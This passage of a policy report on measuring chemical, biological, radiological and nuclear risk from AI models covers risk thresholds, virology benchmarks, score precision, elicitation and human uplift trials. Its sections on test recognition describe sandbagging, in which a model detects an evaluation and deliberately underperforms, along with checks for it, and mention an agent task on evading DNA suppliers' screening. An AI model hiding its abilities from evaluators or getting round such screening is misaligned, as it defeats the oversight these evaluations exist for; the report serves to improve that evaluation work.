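| Chemical | Controlled ingredients, and the difficulty of making and handling large amounts | Something in planning and production, less in obtaining ingredients |
| Radiological | Access to strong radioactive sources, which states license and guard | Little, since knowledge is a smaller part of the problem |
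| Nuclear | Material and industrial plants that states control | Little for individuals, possibly more for a state programme that already has both |

If the chance at stage 3 of the invented example were 0.001 instead of 0.4, because states guard the material, the overall chance would be 0.005% without the model and 0.0125% with it. The model's help at stage 2 would still multiply the risk by 2.5, but it would add less than a hundredth of a percentage point instead of three points. A threshold set as a multiple would treat the two cases alike, while one set in expected deaths would treat them very differently. A threshold in expected deaths would also account for the fact that a nuclear explosion could kill far more people than most chemical attacks.

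The methods consortium members have published do not yet cover all CBRN risks. Righetti models one biological scenario, and by December 2025 Murray and colleagues had tested their method in depth only on cyberattacks, though they expect it to work for CBRN risk. Cybersecurity modellers can use a shared catalogue of attackers' steps called MITRE ATT&CK, but Jackson and colleagues found no equivalent for CBRN. The chemical, radiological and nuclear parts of Lot 1 will therefore have less published work on AI to build on than the biological part.

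Nuclear terrorism has a risk literature that predates today's language models, but Righetti cites it partly as a warning. Matthew Bunn in 2006 and John Mueller in 2009 used similar risk models and reached vastly different conclusions. Governments may have better estimates that they keep secret. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows for such secrecy in testing, since its examples of evaluation methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", in which harmless tasks stand in for secret ones.

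### What the Code requires

Signatories of the Code must develop an "appropriate" number of CBRN risk scenarios at an "appropriate" level of detail. They must then model how the risk could become real and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The methods must be at least state of the art, but the results don't have to be numbers. They can be a score such as "moderate" or a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact".

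Signatories must also set risk tiers, the Code's term for thresholds. Tiers are compulsory for CBRN risks, but for some other risks signatories may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable. A provider must define each tier in terms of what the model can do, and may add estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The provider must also describe the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier that any of them has already reached.

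METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the Code, includes an example of a measurable tier for cyberattacks. A model reaches this tier if it succeeds half the time at challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A biological tier could work similarly, for instance by using Righetti's figure of 10% of graduates. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code and does not represent METR's recommendations.

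When a provider compares its model with the tiers, it must leave a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people might get round. In the invented example, a provider with a limit of 0.4 at stage 2 might decide to act at 0.3. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but doesn't specify how wide it must be.

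Jackson and colleagues give a further reason for a wide margin. A set of scenarios covers only some of the ways harm could happen, so the total is closer to a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is enough to compare two safeguards, but someone deciding whether a risk is tolerable needs to know how bad it could be.

They also point out that the field has not agreed on what state-of-the-art risk modelling is, although the Code requires it. Until the field agrees, the AI Office will find it hard to fault a provider that describes its scenarios in words and calls the risk "moderate". The Office could compare providers' work with the Lot 1 consortium's risk model.

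### Providers' own thresholds

The largest providers had thresholds before the Code required them. They publish these in their safety frameworks: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The table paraphrases the main thresholds, and the companies revise the wording from time to time.

| Provider and threshold | Whom the model would help | What it would help them do | Fields |
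|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain, and use, known types of weapon with catastrophic potential | Chemical and biological |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Stronger groups, such as expert teams with moderate resources | Do the same with new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes | Chemical and biological |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Create known threats | Chemical and biological |
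| OpenAI, Critical | Experts; or no one, if the model can do the whole job with tools | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or produce one without human involvement | Chemical and biological |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN Uplift Level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale in set scenarios | All four |

CB-1 and High both concern novices and known weapons, but CB-1 includes using the weapon, while High refers to creating it. A model that helped a novice make a weapon but not use it could therefore reach High without reaching CB-1. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so help that a novice could get from an older AI model still counts. Comparing the same model with everything available today would show less uplift.

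CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical threshold differ more. Both concern new threats, but Critical also covers a model that works without human involvement. A model could conceivably do that with a known agent before it could help experts invent a new one. Google DeepMind's threshold is different in kind because it refers to expected harm as well as to what the model can do. Whether a model crosses it therefore depends partly on the assumed number of attackers and the damage they would do.

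None of these definitions includes a number. Suppose a trial found that a model helped 10% more science graduates to complete a safe laboratory task. Righetti's estimate suggests that this would matter a great deal, but each company would have to decide whether 10% amounts to "significant" or "meaningful" help. Jackson and colleagues argue that such wording is too vague to enforce consistently. For the same reason, the AI Office can't assume that one company's model is more dangerous than another's just because it has crossed a threshold with a more alarming name.

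Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds also leave out radiological and nuclear weapons, which are part of the Code's CBRN risk. A signatory with only chemical and biological tiers would need to explain to the AI Office how it decides that radiological and nuclear risks are acceptable.

### Which evidence answers which step

Evaluators who share a threshold could still disagree about whether a model had crossed it, because they test different things. In August 2026 NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, started a working group on biological evaluations, with technical input from SecureBio. The group brings together evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US, and NTI expects it to publish shared terms and a minimum standard for reporting results. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*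 distinguishes four things that an evaluation may assess. The table matches them with the steps of a risk model.

| What evaluators test | What they can learn | Where it fits in a risk model |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying model | Whether it can do tasks relevant to a stage | Judging where the model could help |
| A configured system, meaning the model with its instructions, settings and tools | What it can do in the form an actor might use | Judging where it could help, under realistic conditions |
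| Safeguards | Whether refusals, filters and other controls stop the help in the tested set-up | Estimating how much of the help reaches the actor |
| Human performance with and without AI | How much better people like the participants do the task | Estimating the change in the chance at a stage |

One kind of test result can't replace another. A refusal, for instance, is evidence about a model's safeguards, not its knowledge. A low score on a knowledge test can help rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive enough and the evaluators elicited the model's best performance. A high score may indicate little added risk if the actor still lacks materials or laboratory skill. A test of whether the model can correct a failed experiment is usually more informative, because it may show that the model could help an actor get through a stage that would otherwise have stopped them.

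None of the four kinds of evaluation measures risk directly. Evaluators can help estimate the chances at each stage, but estimates of how many people would try and how much harm they would do have to come from historical records, intelligence and expert judgement. AI companies have no special knowledge of either, and may know less than governments do. The AI Office could therefore give every provider the same estimates of attempts and harm, so that providers would disagree only about their models.

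## Testing what the model can do

Once a risk model lists the stages of an attack where AI might help, evaluators can test whether a particular AI model can do the work in those stages. They usually test the model alone first, because trials with people take longer and cost more.

### From question sets to agent tasks

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. A computer can put the questions to each new model and mark most of the answers. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that benchmarks are the only biological risk tests that produce numbers people can easily compare across companies and over time. Benchmark makers also tend to publish example questions, so readers can usually tell what a score means.

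Long-form tasks cost more. The model writes a plan or an explanation, and experts mark it against a list of what a good answer must and must not contain. Experts may also question the model freely. When SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours talking with the models. Given the samples and aim of a real project, the later version proposed experiments that largely matched a then-unpublished follow-up study. It also misread a published paper and kept defending its mistake until an expert pointed it out. A test with a fixed answer key would probably not have revealed either behaviour.

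In agent tasks, the model uses tools such as web search, a programming environment and specialist software over many steps, then submits a result such as a file or a program. Software can often grade the result, but biologists and engineers have to build the task, and they have to read the records to find out why an agent failed.

### Screening models before the costly tests

In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposed a way to limit how many models need the expensive tests. He suggests two triggers for classifying a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk: strong general abilities, and harmful tendencies shown on safety benchmarks. He wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre as an outside expert, so it does not represent the Commission's position.

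To save money, he would run the tests in two tiers. Every model would take inexpensive tests of general ability and efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored below a set threshold and showed no warning signs of those two risks would normally need no further testing. All other models, and any model meant for a high-risk use such as medical diagnosis, would take targeted tests for CBRN and other risks.

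Vanschoren's first tier contains no CBRN test, although he warns that a model with unremarkable general scores may still have dangerous specialist abilities. A modest model trained heavily on biology papers could pass through this tier unnoticed. Adding a few dozen virology and chemistry questions would take little effort and close much of the gap.

The proposal covers which models belong in the top class, so providers of models already in that class would still have to assess CBRN risk. But the AI Office could use the same approach to ration the Lot 1 consortium's time. It could run question sets on every new model and order agent tasks only for models that score above a set level.

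### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is one of the three benchmarks that AI companies use most for biological risk, according to Epoch AI. It measures how well a model can work out why a laboratory experiment failed and what to try next. Virologists learn much of this from colleagues and practice, so tests of textbook knowledge miss it. Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* lists the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC as SecureBio's partners in the VCT study.

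SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team made its virology test. The team recruited 68 virologists with an average of almost six years' research experience, who wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. The team also gave the questions to non-experts with web search and removed any that the non-experts could answer. Of the remaining 322 questions, 221 include an image and the rest are text only. The test leaves out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that the team judged too hazardous.

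The questions exist in open-ended and multiple-choice versions. In SecureBio's multiple-response format, a model has to select all the correct answers to get credit, which makes it hard to score by guessing. If a question had five statements to accept or reject, a model guessing at random would get all five right once in 32 tries on average.

Expert virologists answered questions in their declared specialities to set a baseline. The table compares their average score with models' scores from 2025 and April 2026.

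| Who took the test | Score | Share of experts outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, later pre-release version | 52.0% | 100% |

SecureBio found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, already scored above the median virologist, though nobody had measured this at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outperform every expert, and GPT-5.5 was the second.

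The experts' low average score, about one-fifth, doesn't measure how often virologists are wrong in their work, because each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and a competent colleague may see the problem differently. In a real laboratory, that colleague would also consult others before deciding. SecureBio attributes the models' lead to their training data, which contain the views of many experts and so make the models good at finding the consensus. It also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Some of those keys may be wrong, so even a perfect virologist might not score 100%.

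The VCT covers standard methods that researchers use every day for beneficial work, so it does not directly measure how dangerous a model is.

### Newer tests in biology

SecureBio has since built tests for other parts of biology and for agents. The table gives the April 2026 results for the later pre-release version of GPT-5.5.

| Test | What it covers | Form | GPT-5.5 result |
|---|---|---|---|
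| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | Text questions | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | Laboratory work on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse | Text questions | 64.7% |
| World Class Bio (WCB) | Rare knowledge that only a few leading experts have | 96 open questions, marked by rubric | 53.2% |
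| ABC-Bench | Designing and assembling DNA | Three agent tasks | Above the median expert on all three |
| ABLE | Using specialist AI tools for protein design | Nine agent tasks | Inconclusive, because the model often refused |

GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert on the first two tests. On WCB it outperformed all but one expert, who answered only two questions. The percentages can't show that the model is better at working with dangerous pathogens than at routine molecular biology, because nobody has matched the tests for difficulty.

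*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three tasks: designing pieces of DNA that fit together, programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA, and a harder design task that tests whether an agent could evade DNA suppliers' safety checks. Human experts averaged 33% on the first design task, 20% on the robot task and 22% on the evasion task. All the models that answered did better than the median expert. They did best on the tasks with well-documented methods and worst on the evasion task, which has no published method.

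The experts had at most five hours per task, earned $200 for each one they finished and could not use AI. For each task, only 9 to 13 experts' answers counted. Liu and colleagues corrected simple slips in the experts' code, such as wrong indentation, but other programming errors still lowered their scores. Part of the models' advantage may therefore be that they program better than most biologists. That skill would still help an attacker who can't program, but would matter less to a team with its own programmer.

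Nemesys Insights, the Lot 1 subcontractor with expertise in all four CBRN fields, has written a benchmark for bacterial threats. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the benchmark has about 1,000 prompts arranged along the steps of an attack, and the Forum was waiting for a review of information hazards (knowledge that could cause harm if it spread) before releasing it. The Forum, an association of AI companies, helped pay for this benchmark and, through its AI Safety Fund, the VCT. Both may be used to test its members' models.

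### Chemical, radiological and nuclear knowledge

SecureBio's tests above do not cover chemical weapons or radiological and nuclear materials. For chemistry, evaluators can use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry. But the Intelligibberish blog post *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026) reports that leading models now get near-perfect scores on it. AI Luminate, a set of safety tests from the industry group MLCommons, has a CBRN category, but it measures how well a model resists harmful requests rather than what it knows.

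Providers' own testing can also cover some of these risks more than others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large model that anyone can download from the US company Reflection. Its safety chapter has sections on biological and chemical weapons but none on radiological or nuclear ones.

For chemistry, the Lot 1 consortium could copy much of the VCT's method by asking chemists to write troubleshooting questions about safe, related processes. Nuclear questions are harder to produce because many of the people who could write or check them work under secrecy rules. Governments may have classified tests, and harmless proxy tasks could cover some of the same skills. A nuclear benchmark would also be a weaker measure of risk than a biological one, since the main obstacle to making a nuclear weapon is getting the material.

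### What the Code requires of a test

Appendix 3.1 of the Code of Practice requires "high scientific and technical rigour" and divides it into three qualities. Internal validity means the result is as accurate as possible under the test's conditions. A signatory can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, and steps to keep test questions out of the training data. External validity means the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A signatory can support this by documenting how the test differs from real use. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results from the same data and methods. A signatory can support this by giving the AI Office its test data and code securely.

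Tests that are easy to reproduce can be less realistic. A multiple-choice virology test is easy to reproduce but only loosely resembles laboratory work. A long conversation between an expert and the model is more realistic, but it is harder to reproduce because a second expert would ask different questions. Signatories therefore need more than one kind of test to meet the standard.

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and further training to bring out the most a model can do. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that the test misses abilities the model has, and the risk that the model deceives the evaluators, for instance by underperforming on purpose. At a minimum, signatories must match the elicitation skills of the attackers in their risk scenarios. Their elicitation must also match how people are likely to use the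 model. For example, a provider that plans to release its model with web search would need to test it with web search.

How much elicitation is needed depends on the scenario. For a novice using a chatbot, evaluators might need only good prompts and ordinary tools. If the provider lets anyone download the model, evaluators should also fine-tune it, because a skilled group could do the same.

The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of AI companies also recorded which elicitation techniques they reported. Anthropic reported using extended reasoning, tools, revised prompts, a helpful-only version and repeated attempts in its CBRN tests. OpenAI described custom training, prompting and supporting software, but did not specify which tests used each. Google DeepMind reported careful prompting for its CBRN tests, but tools and supporting software only for other risks. xAI, which has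 signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, did not mention elicitation.

ABC-Bench shows how a test's set-up can affect its result. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a real laboratory robot, and the model did better than in the simulated version of the task. They think this is because it didn't always check its work in the simulation, although it had the software to do so. In the laboratory, a human assistant sent back each error message until the program ran. An attacker could do the same, so scoring only the model's unaided attempt would understate how much it could help them.

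### How precise a score is

Suppose a model answers 141 of the VCT's 322 questions correctly, which is 43.8%, the same score as o3. The questions are a sample of all the virology problems the team could have chosen, and another 322 would have given a slightly different score. The usual formula for the standard error, where p is the score and n is the number of questions, gives

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.438 × 0.562/322) ≈ 0.028.

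A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors, or 5.4 percentage points, either way, so it runs from roughly 38% to 49%. With only the 101 text questions, it would run from about 34% to 53%. A provider with a threshold of 45% couldn't be confident from either result that its model was below the threshold.

SecureBio reports a score of 52.0% for GPT-5.5, with a much narrower margin of plus or minus 0.3 points, based on at least ten runs. That margin most likely reflects only how much the score varied between runs on the same questions. More runs would narrow it further but would not reduce the uncertainty from having only 322 questions.

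Evaluators may also let a model try each question several times and count the question as passed if any attempt is right. Anthropic has reported results of this kind for five attempts, written as pass@5. The effect depends on how the model's mistakes are distributed. Here are three models that would all score 44% with one attempt:

| How the model performs | Score with one attempt | Score with five attempts |
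|---|---|---|
| Always right on 44% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 44% | 44% |
| Always right on 30%, with a 20% chance on each of the others | 44% | 77% |
| A 44% chance on every question | 44% | 94% |

In the last row, the chance of failing all five attempts is 0.56^5, or about 6%. GPT-5.5 was probably closer to the first row, because a 52% chance on every VCT question would have given a standard error of about 0.9 points over ten runs, three times the margin SecureBio reported.

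A high pass@5 score is worrying only if the user can pick out the right answer. A user with five versions of a program can run them all to see which one works, but one with five conflicting explanations for a failed experiment may need an expert to choose between them, or may have to spend weeks trying each one. Evaluators should therefore report the scores for one attempt and for several, and explain which is more realistic for the scenario.

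### When a test stops being informative

A benchmark becomes saturated when most strong models score close to the maximum. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated". A saturated test can still help show that a weak model lacks an ability, but it can't distinguish a model that knows the basics from one that could help an expert.

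In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the benchmark questions that are still useful. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Many tasks were no longer informative, but a set of harder ones were. Recent models had improved most on difficult tasks that researchers think matter for real-world risk. Evaluators could therefore drop the easy questions and spend the money on writing harder ones. Vanschoren suggests reviewing safety benchmarks about every six months.

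A model can match the best expert tested and still score well below full marks. GPT-5.5 answered only about half of the VCT correctly, but no expert in the sample had done better. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written as he stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI group, Donoughe warns that experts will eventually be unable to write the answer keys. One solution is to have models predict the results of new experiments, then run the experiments to check. He notes that this won't work for new ideas or judgements about which research to pursue, because nobody may know for years whether they were good. SecureBio plans to release a successor to the VCT.

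### Leaked questions

If test questions end up in a model's training data, the model can repeat the answers without being able to solve similar problems. Test-makers often add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test and remove it from their data. This works only if developers look for the string and everyone who copies the questions also copies the string.

Evaluators can check whether test questions leaked into a model's training data by writing new questions meant to be equally hard. Suppose a model scores 60% on 300 old questions and 45% on 100 new ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 11 points, so leakage would be a serious possibility. The new questions might also be harder, so evaluators should give both sets to an older model whose training ended before anyone wrote the old questions. If that model scores about the same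 on both sets, leakage becomes the likelier explanation.

### Refusals that look like inability

A model scores zero on any question it refuses to answer, even if it could have answered correctly. In SecureBio's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the HPCT questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 35%. SecureBio therefore also calculates refusal-corrected scores, which count only the questions a model answered.

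Neither method is fully satisfactory. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, refuses 35 and answers 45 of the other 65 correctly. Its raw score is 45%, and its corrected score, which leaves out refusals, is 69%. Its true ability could be anywhere from 45%, if it would have failed every question it refused, to 80%, if it would have answered them all correctly. The corrected score is reliable only if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest, which is doubtful because models tend to refuse the most sensitive ones.

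A model can also give part of an answer while refusing. On several ABLE tasks, GPT-5.5 declined to help but then offered an "alternative" that met some of the task's requirements. SecureBio had switched off the content filters for this assessment, but the model was not a helpful-only version, so its training still made it refuse. Evaluators testing the safeguards should count these partial answers as safeguard failures.

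### Models that recognise a test

Open refusals are easy to count, but a model that detects a test and deliberately gives wrong answers, a behaviour researchers call sandbagging, would look incapable. The Code lists a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated among the possible sources of systemic risk.

Liu and colleagues worded ABC-Bench's evasion task to hide its purpose, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every version of it. Disguising a dangerous question may therefore not be enough to get a normal answer. The models refused openly, so this isn't evidence of sandbagging.

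Evaluators can look for several signs of sandbagging, though these checks can't prove that a model performed as well as it could. A model might fail easy questions but answer harder ones on the same subject, or mention the test in its chain of thought. It might do much better when the same problem appears in an ordinary-looking conversation. Evaluators can also fine-tune the model on a few harmless biology questions. That wouldn't teach it much virology, so a large jump in its virology score would suggest that it already had the knowledge.

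### From good answers to laboratory work

The VCT measures single answers, but a failed experiment usually leads to a long exchange in which each reply depends on what happened in the laboratory. Some critics argue that only people who already know a lot of virology could ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly agrees, but replies that tutorials, manuals and AI models can help a novice get far enough for those questions to arise.

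Liu and colleagues' laboratory check is some evidence that success on a computer can carry over to physical experiments. In all three experiments, the robot assembled the DNA correctly using programs the model had written. But the procedure was routine and used a commercial kit, and a trained assistant had set up the equipment and loaded the robot. The check can't show how a novice would manage a long project in which cells die, samples become contaminated and nobody knows which step went wrong.

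Mueller and Donoughe acknowledge that it is still unclear how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk. Trials with people can partly answer this. Until evaluators have results from such trials, they should treat a high score as a reason to investigate further rather than convert it directly into a probability of harm.

### Private or public questions

The Lot 1 contract calls for private tests, which make leakage and coaching harder and keep hazardous questions out of circulation. For similar reasons, SecureBio keeps ABLE for independent assessments and does not license it to AI companies. Keeping tests private matters most when money or a release date depends on the result, because a provider then has a strong incentive to train its model for the test.

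Keeping test questions secret means fewer people can find mistakes in them. SecureBio noticed possible errors in the VCT's answer keys even after experts had reviewed every question. Donoughe adds that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree, even on topics that seem uncontroversial. A small team working in secret could easily write questions that look sound to its own members but that other specialists would dispute. If the Commission relied on such a test to restrict a model, the provider would have good grounds to question whether the answers were right.

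Signatories of the Code have committed to making their evaluations reproducible. The Code doesn't bind the Commission when it runs its own tests, but the Commission could adopt the same standard voluntarily. It could have a few outside specialists review the private questions under a duty of secrecy. It could also publish how the team wrote the questions, experts' scores, the confidence intervals and a harmless sample question. SecureBio already does something similar with a public dashboard, which shows scores from a single standardised procedure even for tests whose questions are not public.

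The Commission should also run a public benchmark alongside each private one. If a model scored far higher than its predecessors' results would suggest on the public questions, but not on the private ones, the AI Office would have reason to suspect that the developer had trained it for the public test. When a new set of private questions replaces an old one, the Commission could publish the harmless questions from the old set so that virologists and chemists outside the project could check the answers.

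## Measuring how much the model helps people

To measure uplift, researchers give one group of people access to an AI model, withhold it from a similar group, and compare how well the two groups do the same task. The Code of Practice lists human uplift studies among its examples of evaluation methods but does not require one.

The word "uplift" is contested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

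### People, comparison and task

The participants should resemble the actor in the risk scenario. For a scenario about novices, researchers can recruit students or office staff with little laboratory experience. Experts are scarcer and more expensive, but some biosecurity researchers think they matter more because a trained person needs less help to become dangerous. Mueller and Donoughe call the uplift of "super-experts" the most challenging case to measure.

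The comparison group can usually search the internet but may not use AI. This ban has become harder to enforce because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that participants in this group may also consult a chatbot after hours or get AI advice from someone in the other group. Either would make the model look less helpful than it is. The standard also says that incentives can dramatically affect how well people perform.

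It would be unethical to ask volunteers to make a weapon, so researchers need a harmless task that demands similar skills. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) lists what such a task needs, in order of importance. It must be safe even if a participant makes a likely mistake. It must be hard enough that few people or none finish it without the model, and it must resemble something the actor in the scenario would do. It should also be split into segments, so that someone who fails one can still try the next, and its results shouldn't depend on an observer's opinion.

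Requiring a hard task can make a small effect difficult to measure. If almost nobody in the comparison group succeeds and the model helps only a little, almost nobody in the group using the model will succeed either, and the researchers will have too few successes to compare. Scoring each segment separately gives them more results to compare, but finishing the first half of a procedure is weaker evidence about an attack than finishing all of it.

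Laboratory studies need approval from an ethics board, which checks that participants know what they are agreeing to and can leave without penalty, and from a biosafety committee, which checks the materials. Participants need safety training and supervision, but the supervisors mustn't teach them how to do the task. The organisers also have to consider what they publish, because a detailed account of where novices went wrong could help other novices.

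### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest and longest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them work at Active Site, a US non-profit. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, was one of three funders, and staff from SecureBio and several AI companies helped design the trial.

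The trial lasted from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The team recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and gave each of them four hours of training in using AI models. It then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The providers' safety classifiers were off. Participants came in for 39 sessions of four hours each.

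Five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team told participants what to achieve but not how to do it, and left them to find the right equipment and materials in a stocked laboratory. Participants could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The team used a virus that does not cause disease and kept the tasks biologically separate so that their products could not be combined into anything dangerous. An ethics board and a biosafety committee approved the work, and an advisory board assessed the risks of publishing it.

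Before the trial began, the team registered its main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. The rates for individual tasks in the table come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
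| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The difference on the main measure was not statistically significant, and two more successes in the group with models would have reversed its direction. Among all 153 participants, the groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, though cell culture came closest (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, and this difference was significant.

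Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis that they had not planned in advance. It pooled the results of all five tasks while allowing for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this type by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the Bayesian model's assumptions hold, was 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

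The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. The group with models had more people reach each step, except for the final completion of the DNA task. The models seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, without helping noticeably more of them finish within eight weeks.

Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase the number of novices who completed the whole procedure, but were associated with a modest benefit. They warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project, and better tools or more practice with AI might have helped them more. The finding of no large effect also depends heavily on the unplanned analysis. On the main measure alone, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs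 from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone and a model doubles that to 13.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

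= 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.00436 ≈ 317 people,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. That is about 640 people in all, four times as many as took part. The formula uses the normal approximation, which treats the difference between two proportions as if it followed a bell curve. Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better but is more cautious, and would need roughly 350 per group. They also tested in one direction only, for a benefit, which lowers the two figures to about 250 and 280.

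The researchers had expected far more successes, assuming that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet and 40.4% with the models. At those rates, 75 people per group would have been enough to detect the difference. At the success rate they actually saw, they calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

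The number of people needed depends strongly on how often the comparison group succeeds. The table applies the same formula to three cases.

| Success with internet only | Success with the model | Ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 | about 320 |
| 6.6% | 9.2% | 1.4 | about 1,640 |
| 55.3% (the rate for cell culture) | 77.4% | 1.4 | about 70 |

The trial's evidence on absolute gains is firmer. The group with AI models did 1.4 percentage points worse, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points worse to 7 points better, calculated by Newcombe's method, which is suitable for small counts. The interval excludes a gain of 10 points, the laboratory threshold in the bioterrorism model by Righetti, a senior author of this trial. The mid-2025 AI models therefore probably fell short of his threshold under the trial's conditions, although his model concerned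 graduates and a different task.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands

Many people took the result to mean that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that text can't convey. Participants' views support this to some extent, as both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) offered another explanation. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a US research institute, the three reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing anything by hand. In the original data, 56 of the 77 people with models had requested the correct materials, but many had also requested wrong ones and used them. Only 29 went into their last attempt with a combination that could have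 worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

The success rate at the hands-on step was therefore 41% (12 out of 29), not 21% (12 out of 56). Many of the failures came at an earlier step, which required no manual skill and on which the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions.

The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. Even if a new model answers an old question correctly, a novice may still fail the rest of the task. Still, the reanalysis makes it risky to assume that a trial with newer models would produce the same null result.

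### Trials with plans and questions

Providers have mostly run shorter trials, in which people write a plan or a protocol and experts mark it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and gave only Anthropic credit for a trial. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans.

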